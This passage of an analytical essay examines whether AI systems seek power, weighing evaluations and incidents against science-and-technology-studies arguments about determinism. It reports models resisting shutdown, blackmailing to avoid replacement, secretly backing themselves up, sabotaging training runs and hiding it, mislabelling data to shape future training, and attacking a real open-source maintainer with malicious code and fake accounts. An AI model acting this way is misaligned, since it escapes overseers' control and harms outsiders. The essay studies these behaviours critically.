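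### Blackmail and shutdown

The best-known test of self-preservation is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In one fictional scenario, an agent with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace the agent that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs, as did Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

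Critics say the scenario is contrived. The researchers put the threat and a way to counter it in the same inbox, and left the agent few other ways to avoid being replaced. In ordinary work, an agent would rarely get such a strong hint about what to do.

A related objection is that the model is playing a role. A scenario with an affair and a deadline resembles stories that lead to blackmail, and a language model is trained on a great many stories. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in about 55 percent of the runs in which its output described the situation as real, and in about 7 percent of those in which its output described it as a test. These results don't fit well with the simplest version of the objection, that models misbehave to give testers what they want. But a model can follow the pattern of a story without mentioning this in its output. In 2025 the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield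 and colleagues compared this kind of research to 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and used too few controls.

The instructions may also conflict. Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave OpenAI's model o3 some maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before o3 finished. The model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in seven with the instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that o3 had two orders, to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, and nobody had told it which came first. When they told the models they tested that shutdown took priority, the models complied. Palisade later found that some other models interfered even when the instruction was explicit, so ambiguity probably explains much, but not all, of the behaviour.

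Even on this reading, o3 did what Omohundro's argument predicts, since it kept itself running to finish its problems. But the Google DeepMind result is evidence against any deeper wish to survive, because a clearer order ended the resistance.

### A second round of scenarios

Anthropic has since made substantial progress against blackmail in the original scenario. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in newer models. They used one AI model to play the users, colleagues and computer systems around the agent under test, and usually ran each scenario 20 times per model. Their rates are not estimates of what happens in ordinary use, because they were searching for bad behaviour and adjusted the scenarios against particular models. A model that does nothing wrong in 20 runs of a scenario could still have a true failure rate of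 up to about 16 percent in it.

In one scenario, an AI company plans a training run that would remove certain abilities from a model. The agent has objected because it thinks the model would no longer be able to withdraw its consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the run without permission in 19 of 20 attempts, and in 11 of those it hid what it had done. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 and Grok 4.3 in three, but both told the team. Overriding the people they worked for is serious, but these agents used access they already had to stop one particular act and didn't try to gain more.

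Another scenario is closer to self-preservation. A Gemini agent had instructions to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator began to do so, the agent reasoned, "First, I need to back myself up," and kept a hidden copy of its memory files after he told it to remove a public one. The instructions covered shutdown explicitly, so conflicting orders can't explain this, but role-play might, because the researchers based the scenario on a widely reported incident involving a similar agent. Lynch and colleagues describe the hidden backup as a single case and don't give a rate.

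Their best-controlled experiment tests something like Bostrom's goal-content integrity. They collected 18 transcripts in which a Claude model refused its operator's instructions, for instance to help with mass surveillance, and asked other models to label each one as compliant or non-compliant. The correct label was always non-compliant. The researchers varied one sentence about what would happen to the labels.

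When the prompt said developers would train future models against anything labelled "non-compliant", Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86 percent of 90 attempts. The rate fell to 17 percent when the prompt said they would train against anything labelled "compliant" instead. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74 percent to 3 percent. Some Claude models still gave wrong labels 4 to 27 percent of the time when they could decline to answer.

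The transcripts and the right answers were the same throughout, and a model that was merely bad at labelling would have had no reason to change its answers, so the models were choosing labels partly by their expected effect on future training. But the behaviour the models were protecting was often another model's refusal, on moral grounds, to do something harmful. Some reasoned about their own development and others about AI models in general. This is evidence that models will act to preserve values they approve of, whether good or bad, but not that they want power. GPT-5.5 mislabelled only 11 percent of the time, but this doesn't show that it is more reliable in general, because the researchers chose transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to care about.

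### Did the models know it was a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0 to about 7 percent. In the training scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear link between mentioning a possible test and behaving better. It secretly interfered in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8.

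*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's internal audits, recognising that it was being tested influenced at least one of the model's choices in 43 percent of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how this changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, good behaviour in a test scenario might mean that the model is safe or only that it noticed the scenario was artificial.

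### An attack on a real project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave several models a "capture the flag" exercise, in which an agent has to break into a small practice network and retrieve secret data. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went outside the practice network and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

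In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to get into the practice network and then noticed that a machine on it contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It searched GitHub for a project that it thought the machine might download software from, and found one whose developers had no connection to the exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When the maintainer objected, the model answered, "I don't think your warning is fair." AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

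The conditions were unusual. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, as it normally did at the time, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its general products. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, so winning within the rules was very hard and perhaps impossible.

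An impossible task may explain why the agent kept looking for other methods, but it does little to excuse attacking a stranger. Impossibility also can't be the full explanation, because Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the exercise as intended.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, which is a useful test of the idea of incoherent errors. If those nine runs are scored as 1 and the others as 0, with 0 as the right answer, the average is about 0.21, so bias² is about 0.04 and variance about 0.17. Nearly 80 percent of the error is incoherent by the simple formula. Yet in the worst run the agent pursued one aim through a long series of obstacles, and one run was enough to put real people at risk. Inconsistency between runs makes such behaviour harder to predict but doesn't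 make a single run less purposeful.

### Why did it keep going?

Mythos 5's reasoning often described the maintainer as a fictional character in the exercise. This is a real example of the role-play objection, because an agent that sincerely believes its target is imaginary hasn't decided to harm anyone.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident with simulated tools. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its record of past work with a summary. The researchers stopped the agent just before it submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 clarifications into the summary, stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the agent continue or asked it direct questions.

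When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. When given all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three of 25. The explicit prohibition therefore usually stopped the attack, even though the information that it would hurt someone had not.

Thorstad took some comfort from GPT-4o's refusal to consider giving people tumours to cure cancer. The replays show that such an answer isn't enough reassurance, because a model can answer a question correctly and act against its answer minutes later. Five other models also frequently continued the attack in situations where they said it would cause harm, though for some of them the gap between what they said and what they did nearly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

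Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use one. In 12 percent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although it really was 2026. Every bad argument favoured the conclusion that let the agent carry on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the agent probably wanted to finish the assigned task. They admit that this is hard to check, because most of the evidence comes from what the model wrote.

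They then placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 percent | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 percent | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 percent | Practical barriers |
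| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 percent | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 percent | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 percent | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 percent | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 percent | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. In terms of Carlsmith's comparison, GPT-5.5 seems not to have attacked mainly because its chance of success was low, so it might attack more often if it were more skilled. Opus 5.5 more often gave a reason for not attacking that would still apply if the attack were easy.

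The figures for newer Claude models are much lower, but those models also suspected that they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers therefore can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting tests. GPT-6 Astra's figure may be too high, because in 89 percent of its runs it correctly said that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might have been more careful if it had thought they were real.

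The results also depend on the scenario. In September 2026 Anthropic reported its own replication of a similar incident, using an exercise that an agent could win only by breaking the rules. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent or less in AISI's exercises. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took these actions only after stating that their environment was simulated.

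### Money for a phone number

Anthropic's September report covers four incidents, separate from AISI's, in which Claude models broke into real systems. In each case the company had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the connection open. The incident with Mythos 5 looks most like resource-seeking. The agent was trying to upload a malicious package to the public collection from which programmers install Python software. It needed an account to do this, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. The phone number cost money, so the agent tried to use login details for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency.

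Nobody had told the agent to get money. Like Bostrom's agents, it worked out that money would help it reach another goal. But when it couldn't pay for a phone number, it found a free email provider instead. An agent that valued money as a general resource would have had a reason to keep looking for it, whereas this one seems to have sought only enough for the phone number. It then uploaded the package, 15 systems installed it, and the agent used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

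Anthropic concluded that the models were pursuing their assigned tasks in all the incidents, and found no evidence of other goals. It also searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of real internet access and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic was judging its own product, and has asked METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. It has already had to correct its July claim that the models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. By September it had decided that this explanation was too generous to the models.

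Anthropic's conclusion still fits the other evidence. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case in which a user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to delete some files but forgot to give it a tool for deleting them. The model emptied the files instead, even though its internal representation of guilt became active as it did so. In that case too, Anthropic thought the model was trying to finish the job by means its user didn't want, and had no hidden goal of its own.

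The agent in the incident on which Lynch and colleagues based their shutdown scenario was not clearly seeking power either. After a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a tool for drawing graphs, rejected its code, the agent published a personal attack on him to try to control his decision about that one piece of code.

AISI's agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could have used, but they didn't necessarily leave them for that purpose. It would be better evidence of stockpiling if an agent had created more accounts than its task required, or had gone back to them during a different task.

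The incidents are therefore strong evidence that agents choose harmful means, but only weak evidence for or against the claim that they want power in general. Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and each exercise had a definite end, the capture of the flag. An agent with such a short, limited task has little reason to accumulate money or computers. None of these agents had an open-ended goal such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible.

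### Nobody chose the target

The STS rebuttals to Ellul are weakest when applied to goal-directed systems, and Mythos 5 behaved like one in its worst July run. When it couldn't get into the practice network, it turned to an outside project, and it pressured that project's maintainer when he blocked it. AISI's staff are responsible for choosing the exercise, enabling internet access and writing the faulty instructions, but none of them chose the outside project or decided to deceive its maintainer.

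But the goal seems to have lasted only as long as the exercise. Mythos 5 was trying to capture a flag because AISI had just given it that goal, whereas the lights agent keeps the same goal year after year. The labelling experiment suggests that some preferences do carry over between tasks, but so far the evidence is mostly about which requests a model thinks AI systems should refuse.

The agents also still depended on people, since they ran on computers that AISI controlled and could turn off. Melman's advice to look for the people in charge therefore worked. AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and it has since stopped giving agents open internet access by default. But by the time AISI discovered the incident, the agent had already sent its code to the project and argued with the maintainer, who had no way to switch it off himself.

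## Which of those answers still hold for AI?

People had chosen nearly everything about Mythos 5, including the text it learned from, the behaviour its trainers rewarded, and whether to build it at all, though nobody at AISI chose the project it attacked. Three of the answers that STS scholars gave to Ellul concern choices like these: people make a machine's goals, people decide whether to build it, and some people gain from calling it unstoppable. None requires the machine to be passive, so all three still hold for goal-directed AI. But each proves less than critics of AI risk sometimes want it to.

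### People make the goals

The power-seeking theorems treat an agent's goal as a random draw, and Thorstad objected that real agents don't get their values that way. Developers shape a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents that people have selected. In post-training, developers choose which kinds of behaviour to reward and which to discourage.

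Company priorities affect these decisions. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted of chat conversations in which the model had no tools, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). That had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat, but customers were starting to use them as agents. Kutasov and colleagues now think this gap in the training was largely responsible for the blackmail in Anthropic's well-known test. David Noble similarly explained numerical control by asking what managers had wanted from their machine tools.

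### Can stories about bad AI make AI bad?

The laser gyroscopes that Donald MacKenzie studied improved partly because firms expected them to and invested accordingly. A forecast about AI can come true more directly, because a language model learns from the text in which people make the forecast. If that text mostly describes AI systems that lie and resist shutdown, a model might learn that AI systems behave this way. Researchers call the result self-fulfilling misalignment, and it would be an unusually literal case of performativity.

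*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports an early experiment. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers generated one set of documents saying that Claude often did this and another saying that it never did, with no examples of the behaviour in either. Training their largest model on the first set raised its rate of reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 percent, and training it on the second lowered the rate to 3.5 percent. But realistic post-training removed nearly all of the worst effects, such as tampering with the tests that graded the model's code.

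Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went further and trained models from scratch. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, and differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. For one model, the researchers replaced about 9 percent of the pretraining data to remove most text about AI. For two others, they added invented news articles, lectures and stories, about 1 percent of the total, showing AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

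They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. The misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, was always one that would help with many goals. In one scenario, adapted from the forecast *AI 2027*, an AI system designing its successor must choose whether to make the successor loyal to the developers or to the current system. The added documents covered situations like those in one group of scenarios, but not those in a second group, which the researchers drew from a textbook.

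| What the model read | Misaligned choices, scenarios like the added documents | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 percent | 40 percent |
| Web text with most AI discussion removed | 31 percent | 22 percent |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51 percent | 40 percent |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9 percent | 6 percent |

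The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, which had no effect on the textbook scenarios. A model that picked at random would score 50 percent, so guessing could partly explain scores of 45 and 51 percent, but not a score of 9 percent. The researchers generated about 2,800 documents for each scenario in the first group, which is close to teaching the model the answers, but the drop to 6 percent in the textbook group shows that what the model learned carried over to new situations.

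Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary one. The model trained on extra text about misaligned AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, contrary to the simple prediction that more bad stories produce a worse model. Bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has a clear concept of it.

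### A larger model mostly forgot the lesson

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the effect on a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one version on about 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through math and coding problems, without any safety training that might have hidden the effect.

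On the original scenarios, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, both versions trained on text about AI behaved at least as well as the one that wasn't. In tests of agents, all three had about the same average score. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment may help simply by making the subject more prominent to the model, however the stories end. It also acknowledges that it may have used too few documents, or the wrong kind.

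In its blackmail test, one of the exceptions, the version trained on text about well-behaved AI did better than the version trained on text about misaligned AI. This fits the findings of Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic. They think Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters, probably from science fiction, because its safety training hadn't covered such a case. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, together with stories about admirable AI systems, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories weren't about blackmail.

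The evidence therefore suggests that stories matter most where later training has left a gap, but it doesn't support blaming them for everything. In May 2026, Anthropic publicly attributed the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (The Next Web, 2026). This leaves out the other half of its own researchers' explanation, the gap in safety training. Although other people wrote the science fiction, Anthropic decided to train on it and what its safety training would cover.

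Some critics conclude that people who worry about AI should stop publishing their fears. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, AI Futures Project's reply on behalf of the *AI 2027* team, argues that post-training has much more influence than pretraining, that one more scenario adds very little to the mass of human writing, and that companies can filter their data if the problem proves serious. The reply is right to reject silence, which would be hard to organise and would leave seventy years of robot stories in place. But it relies too heavily on post-training, since Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that pretraining text can matter again when an agent meets a situation its trainers overlooked.

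### Shaping a goal without getting the one you want

These experiments support the view that people make an AI system's goals, but they give less reason to hope that people will get the goals they intend. Similarly, breeders developed a tomato tough enough to survive California's harvesting machines, but many shoppers disliked its taste.

To reduce blackmail and related misconduct, Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI assistant faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. The rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When they changed the examples so that the assistant also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faced a moral dilemma and asked for advice. The model trained on advice also behaved better in a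 broader set of tests.

After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training. The blackmail score alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of this earlier, narrower method. A year after the original study, Lynch and colleagues were still finding new kinds of failure in frontier models.

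Rewards can also teach a model something nobody wanted. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 kinds of task they knew it could cheat on. In simulated hacking exercises afterwards, the model attacked outside systems to get answers, which it had never done before this training. When it had no score to gain, it appeared well behaved, and the researchers found no sign that it wanted to preserve itself. The rewards explain its goal quite well, so the goal was far from random. But a company that didn't notice the flaws in its tasks could produce the same goal by accident.

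Anthropic could not find a single cause for the biased reasoning Mythos 5 showed in the real incidents. Examples of such reasoning appeared during training, but they didn't become more common as training went on. More alignment training reduced the problem in a separate test, even though the company didn't know where the problem came from. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

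A developer who knows what a model has read and what its training rewarded can predict its goals better than anyone who treats them as random. But to reassure us, the developer has to show that those goals are safe, including in situations the training didn't cover.

### The choices inside Carlsmith's argument

Joe Carlsmith's six-step argument for AI catastrophe contains several claims about what people will do. He attached a probability to each step in 2021, assuming in each case that the earlier steps had come true:

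| Step | Estimate | What it depends on besides the machine |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, building powerful planning agents is possible and affordable | 65 percent | Research funding and the supply of chips |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80 percent | Laws, liability, customers and rivals |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40 percent | What buyers and regulators accept |
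| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65 percent | Where people deploy them and what access they give them |
| This grows until it disempowers all of humanity | 40 percent | Safeguards, and whether people respond together |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent | Mostly a judgement about value |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 percent. If governments weakened the incentives enough to lower the second from 80 to 20 percent, and nothing else changed, the product would fall to about 1.3 percent. The result also depends heavily on what counts as "attractive." A power company that demanded strong evidence of an agent's goals would find fewer misaligned agents attractive, even if the agents stayed the same.

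A strong incentive doesn't compel anyone either. Incentives lead to a dangerous system only if people act on them, so the argument needs some reason to expect that enough people will.

### Is AI inevitable?

Many people in the industry supply that reason by treating advanced AI as inevitable. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that this confidence rests more on beliefs about history than on technical knowledge, and traces it to writers such as Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who announced a coming "singularity" in 1983. Vinge thought we could be more certain that superhuman intelligence would arrive than of how anyone would build it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the same curve of accelerating progress back to the beginning of the universe.

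Forecasts based on such curves have a poor record, overestimating growth in some cases and underestimating it in others. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that technical progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil who prefers curves that level off, once calculated that internet use would settle at around 72 percent, but it has passed 90 percent in the United States.

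Fisher and Severini find reification in newer work too. They say that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, treats technology as a giant living out its own fate. They also doubt the more cautious writers, who call advanced AI probable and cite surveys of experts. In a survey that Bostrom helped to run, 31 percent of those invited replied, and most respondents came from conferences that the survey's organisers had arranged. People who attend a conference on advanced AI may be more likely than their colleagues to expect it.

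This is a fair criticism of the word "inevitable", but less so of "likely". Some of the dispute has also become less philosophical since January 2025, because there is now recorded evidence on whether an AI agent can work alone for a day on breaking into computer systems.

### Does competition take the choice away?

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, offered a better defence of determinism in 2015, one that doesn't treat technology as an actor. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he answered the old objection that technology merely opens a door by saying that "it's military economic competition that forces us through."

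Dafoe called this military–economic adaptationism. When a new technology appears, many groups may ignore it or use it as they please. But if one group uses it in a way that makes that group richer or stronger, the others have to copy that use or lose resources to the group. Nobody has to want the overall result. Dafoe thinks farming may be an example, since it spread even though it probably made the typical person less healthy.

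He doesn't dispute the STS case studies' findings about bicycles. Those studies examine decisions at a small scale, where the people involved do have alternatives. But over centuries and across whole societies, competition removes many of the alternatives that people tried. He thinks critics of determinism were wrong to use small-scale evidence to dismiss claims about the large scale. He also warns reformers against putting their effort where competitors will resist just as hard.

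A small calculation shows how such selection works. Suppose nine of ten equal firms refuse a technology and grow by 10 percent a year, while the tenth adopts it and grows by 20 percent. After about 26 years the tenth firm is bigger than the other nine together. If it grows by 50 percent a year, this takes only about seven years. The bigger the tenth firm's advantage, the less time the others can keep refusing. But the calculation assumes that they let the tenth firm carry on, and the selection stops if they can get a law passed against its use of the technology.

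Competition also favours only what works for the people who adopt it. An agent that takes control from its owner gives that owner little advantage. If such failures came early and stayed small, rivals would learn to avoid that kind of agent, and competition would favour safer ones. This correction fails if an agent works well for years before it takes control, or if the first serious failure harms everyone at once.

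### When the belief drives the race

Fisher and Severini add that people who believe in a transformative AI feel pressure to be the first to build it. According to MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2025 that the "US–China race to AGI" (AGI is AI that matches people across most tasks) was largely a Western story. Chinese public statements put more emphasis on economic modernisation. He feared that the story would come true because it gave companies and armed forces an excuse to cut corners on safety.

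Whether changing the story would help depends on what the competitors want. Suppose each of two companies scores the outcomes as 4 if both pause, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it pauses alone. Let q be the probability a company assigns to its rival pausing. Pausing is then worth 4q and racing is worth 2 + q, so the company should pause if q is more than two-thirds. With these preferences, changing what a company expects its rival to do can change whether it races.

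Now suppose racing alone is worth 4 and a joint pause only 3. Pausing is then worth 3q and racing 2 + 2q, so racing is better whatever the rival does. Better information about the rival no longer helps, so somebody has to change the scores, for example by fining companies that race. Fisher and Severini's argument is strongest in the first situation and Dafoe's in the second.

### What happened when people tried to stop

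In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American biologists asked their colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombined DNA, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments.

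The pause shows that researchers can stop promising work before anyone has been hurt. This was easier because few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money, and there was almost nothing yet to sell. The pause also lasted only about seven months.

Military competition had less influence than Dafoe's theory might suggest. In those same years the Soviet Union was building a secret programme to develop biological weapons through genetic engineering. The United States had given up such weapons in 1969 and did not go back to them, even after a Soviet scientist revealed much of the programme in 1989. One reason may be that it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Competition forces a country to copy a rival only when the rival's advantage matters and nothing else can offset it.

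OpenAI has paused some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August, Axios reported a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

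So a leading company can stop, even during intense competition. But an eleven-day pause sets a company back little, and OpenAI decided when to start again. It changed how it trained the models but still planned to train them. The engineers addressed a problem caused by one technique by adding several more, as Ellul would have expected.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally gives more support to Dafoe. Critics held the decision against the company in a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. Yet in its report on the hacking incidents, Anthropic supported "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", so that safety research could keep ahead of the models' abilities.

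A company with the first set of scores would behave like this, refusing to pause alone but willing to pause with others. So might a company with the second set, since it gives up nothing by supporting an agreement that doesn't yet exist. We would learn more from what the company did if its rivals accepted inspection. Verification would help in the first situation by raising q, and in the second a government could at least use it to identify whom to fine.

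People can therefore choose whether to build AI, but some have more say than others. A single company can choose a short pause or a safer method. A long halt probably requires an authority that can bind the company's competitors too, as Parliament bound the British electricity suppliers. Public resistance can also slow the spread of AI, though a training run can go ahead with the approval of a few executives.

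### Who gains from the warning?

STS scholars also ask who benefits when somebody calls a technology unstoppable. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini collect several answers for AI. According to the investor Marc Andreessen, some executives who warn of disaster want regulations that would shut out new competitors. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two critics of the industry, trace much of its optimism to an ideology they consider friendly to authoritarian rule and eugenics. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, partly explains his own fears by saying he is "mildly depressed".

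Andreessen invests in AI companies, so he has an interest too. A motive isn't enough to refute a claim, because then the warnings and the reassurances would both be false, which is impossible.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares the narratives in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) text that warns of human extinction, Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on harm to marginalised people today. It concludes that each narrative presents AI's course as predetermined and so narrows the policies that people consider.

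The claim about narrowing is convincing, because MIRI's story leads towards central control and Andreessen's towards deregulation, and neither leaves much room for ordinary democratic bargaining. The claim about a predetermined course fits the comparison's own evidence poorly. MIRI wants an international "off switch", and DAIR thinks communities can reject harmful systems. Even Andreessen fears that regulators will hold technology back, which they could hardly do if its course were fixed. The comparison also uses only one text from each group.

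Oldenburg and Papyshev cite stronger evidence from Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who studied government documents on AI from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive but planned to develop it in different ways. Their large promises and investments gave them reason to follow through. This resembles the history of "agribusiness", in which the forecast helped justify the policies that made it come true.

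Motives can also influence the design of an experiment. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". The researchers wanted a result vivid enough to persuade people who had never thought about the risk. This supports the complaint that the scenario was contrived, but it doesn't change what the models did. Rival companies can test the same behaviour, and OpenAI used a version of the scenario in its own experiments.

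A speaker's motive does affect how much we learn from their word alone. Suppose a company would issue a warning with 90 percent probability whether or not the danger was real. Then the warning shouldn't change our estimate of the danger. If the company would warn with 90 percent probability when the danger was real and only 30 percent when it wasn't, we should triple the odds we give to the danger when we hear the warning. Suspicion of the speaker can therefore leave the warning with no value as evidence, but it isn't evidence of safety. We have to look for that in transcripts, experiments and incidents.

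Suspicion is more useful when the speaker proposes a remedy. Samuel Insull was right that one large network could supply Chicago more cheaply, but the regulation he asked for also protected his monopoly. An AI company may also be right about the danger but ask for rules that only very large companies can afford to follow.

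## Could people lose control without any system seeking power?

Bostrom's argument assumes an agent that pursues power because power is useful. Some researchers who share his worry about AI think people could lose control even if nobody builds such an agent. In their scenarios, companies and governments hand one task after another to AI systems that mostly follow instructions, until people have little influence left. Winner would probably call this autonomous technology, since nobody directs the overall result.

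### Getting what we can measure

*What failure looks like* (2019), a blog post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes two kinds of failure. The first is slower and doesn't begin with systems that try to expand their own influence. The second involves such systems, which are much like Bostrom's agents.

Christiano distinguishes goals that can be measured quickly from those that can't. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and send more of the ones that work. If the campaigner wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, trial and error is much less useful, because success can't be measured quickly. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects measurable goals to win out over the others even more often than they do now.

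People would then give AI systems the nearest measurable substitute for what they want. Suppose a police force wants fewer burglaries and tells a system to reduce the number that residents report:

| Policy | Burglaries | Share that residents report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 80 percent | 800 |
| More patrols | 900 | 80 percent | 720 |
| A longer report form | 1,000 | 60 percent | 600 |

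The system would choose the longer form. It doesn't want power, and it has done exactly what the police asked.

One reader of the post gave longer forms as an example of a trick that people would soon notice. Christiano expects that for a while people will notice such tricks, choose better measures and ban the worst abuses. But he thinks this work would eventually become too complicated for them, and they would need more AI systems to do it, which would also be trained on something measurable. The police might end up suppressing complaints and creating a false sense of security. There might never be a moment when most people agreed that something had gone wrong, partly because they would be getting richer.

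*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) argues that AI systems may be harder to catch than people. New York police officers manipulated the crime figures in a system called CompStat, but this eventually became known. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that we can inspect the inside of an AI model more easily than a human brain. Another reader answered that we can at least ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, whereas it is hard to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a post. How hard AI systems are to catch depends largely on whether they replace single officials or whole departments, since a department of people leaves memos and witnesses.

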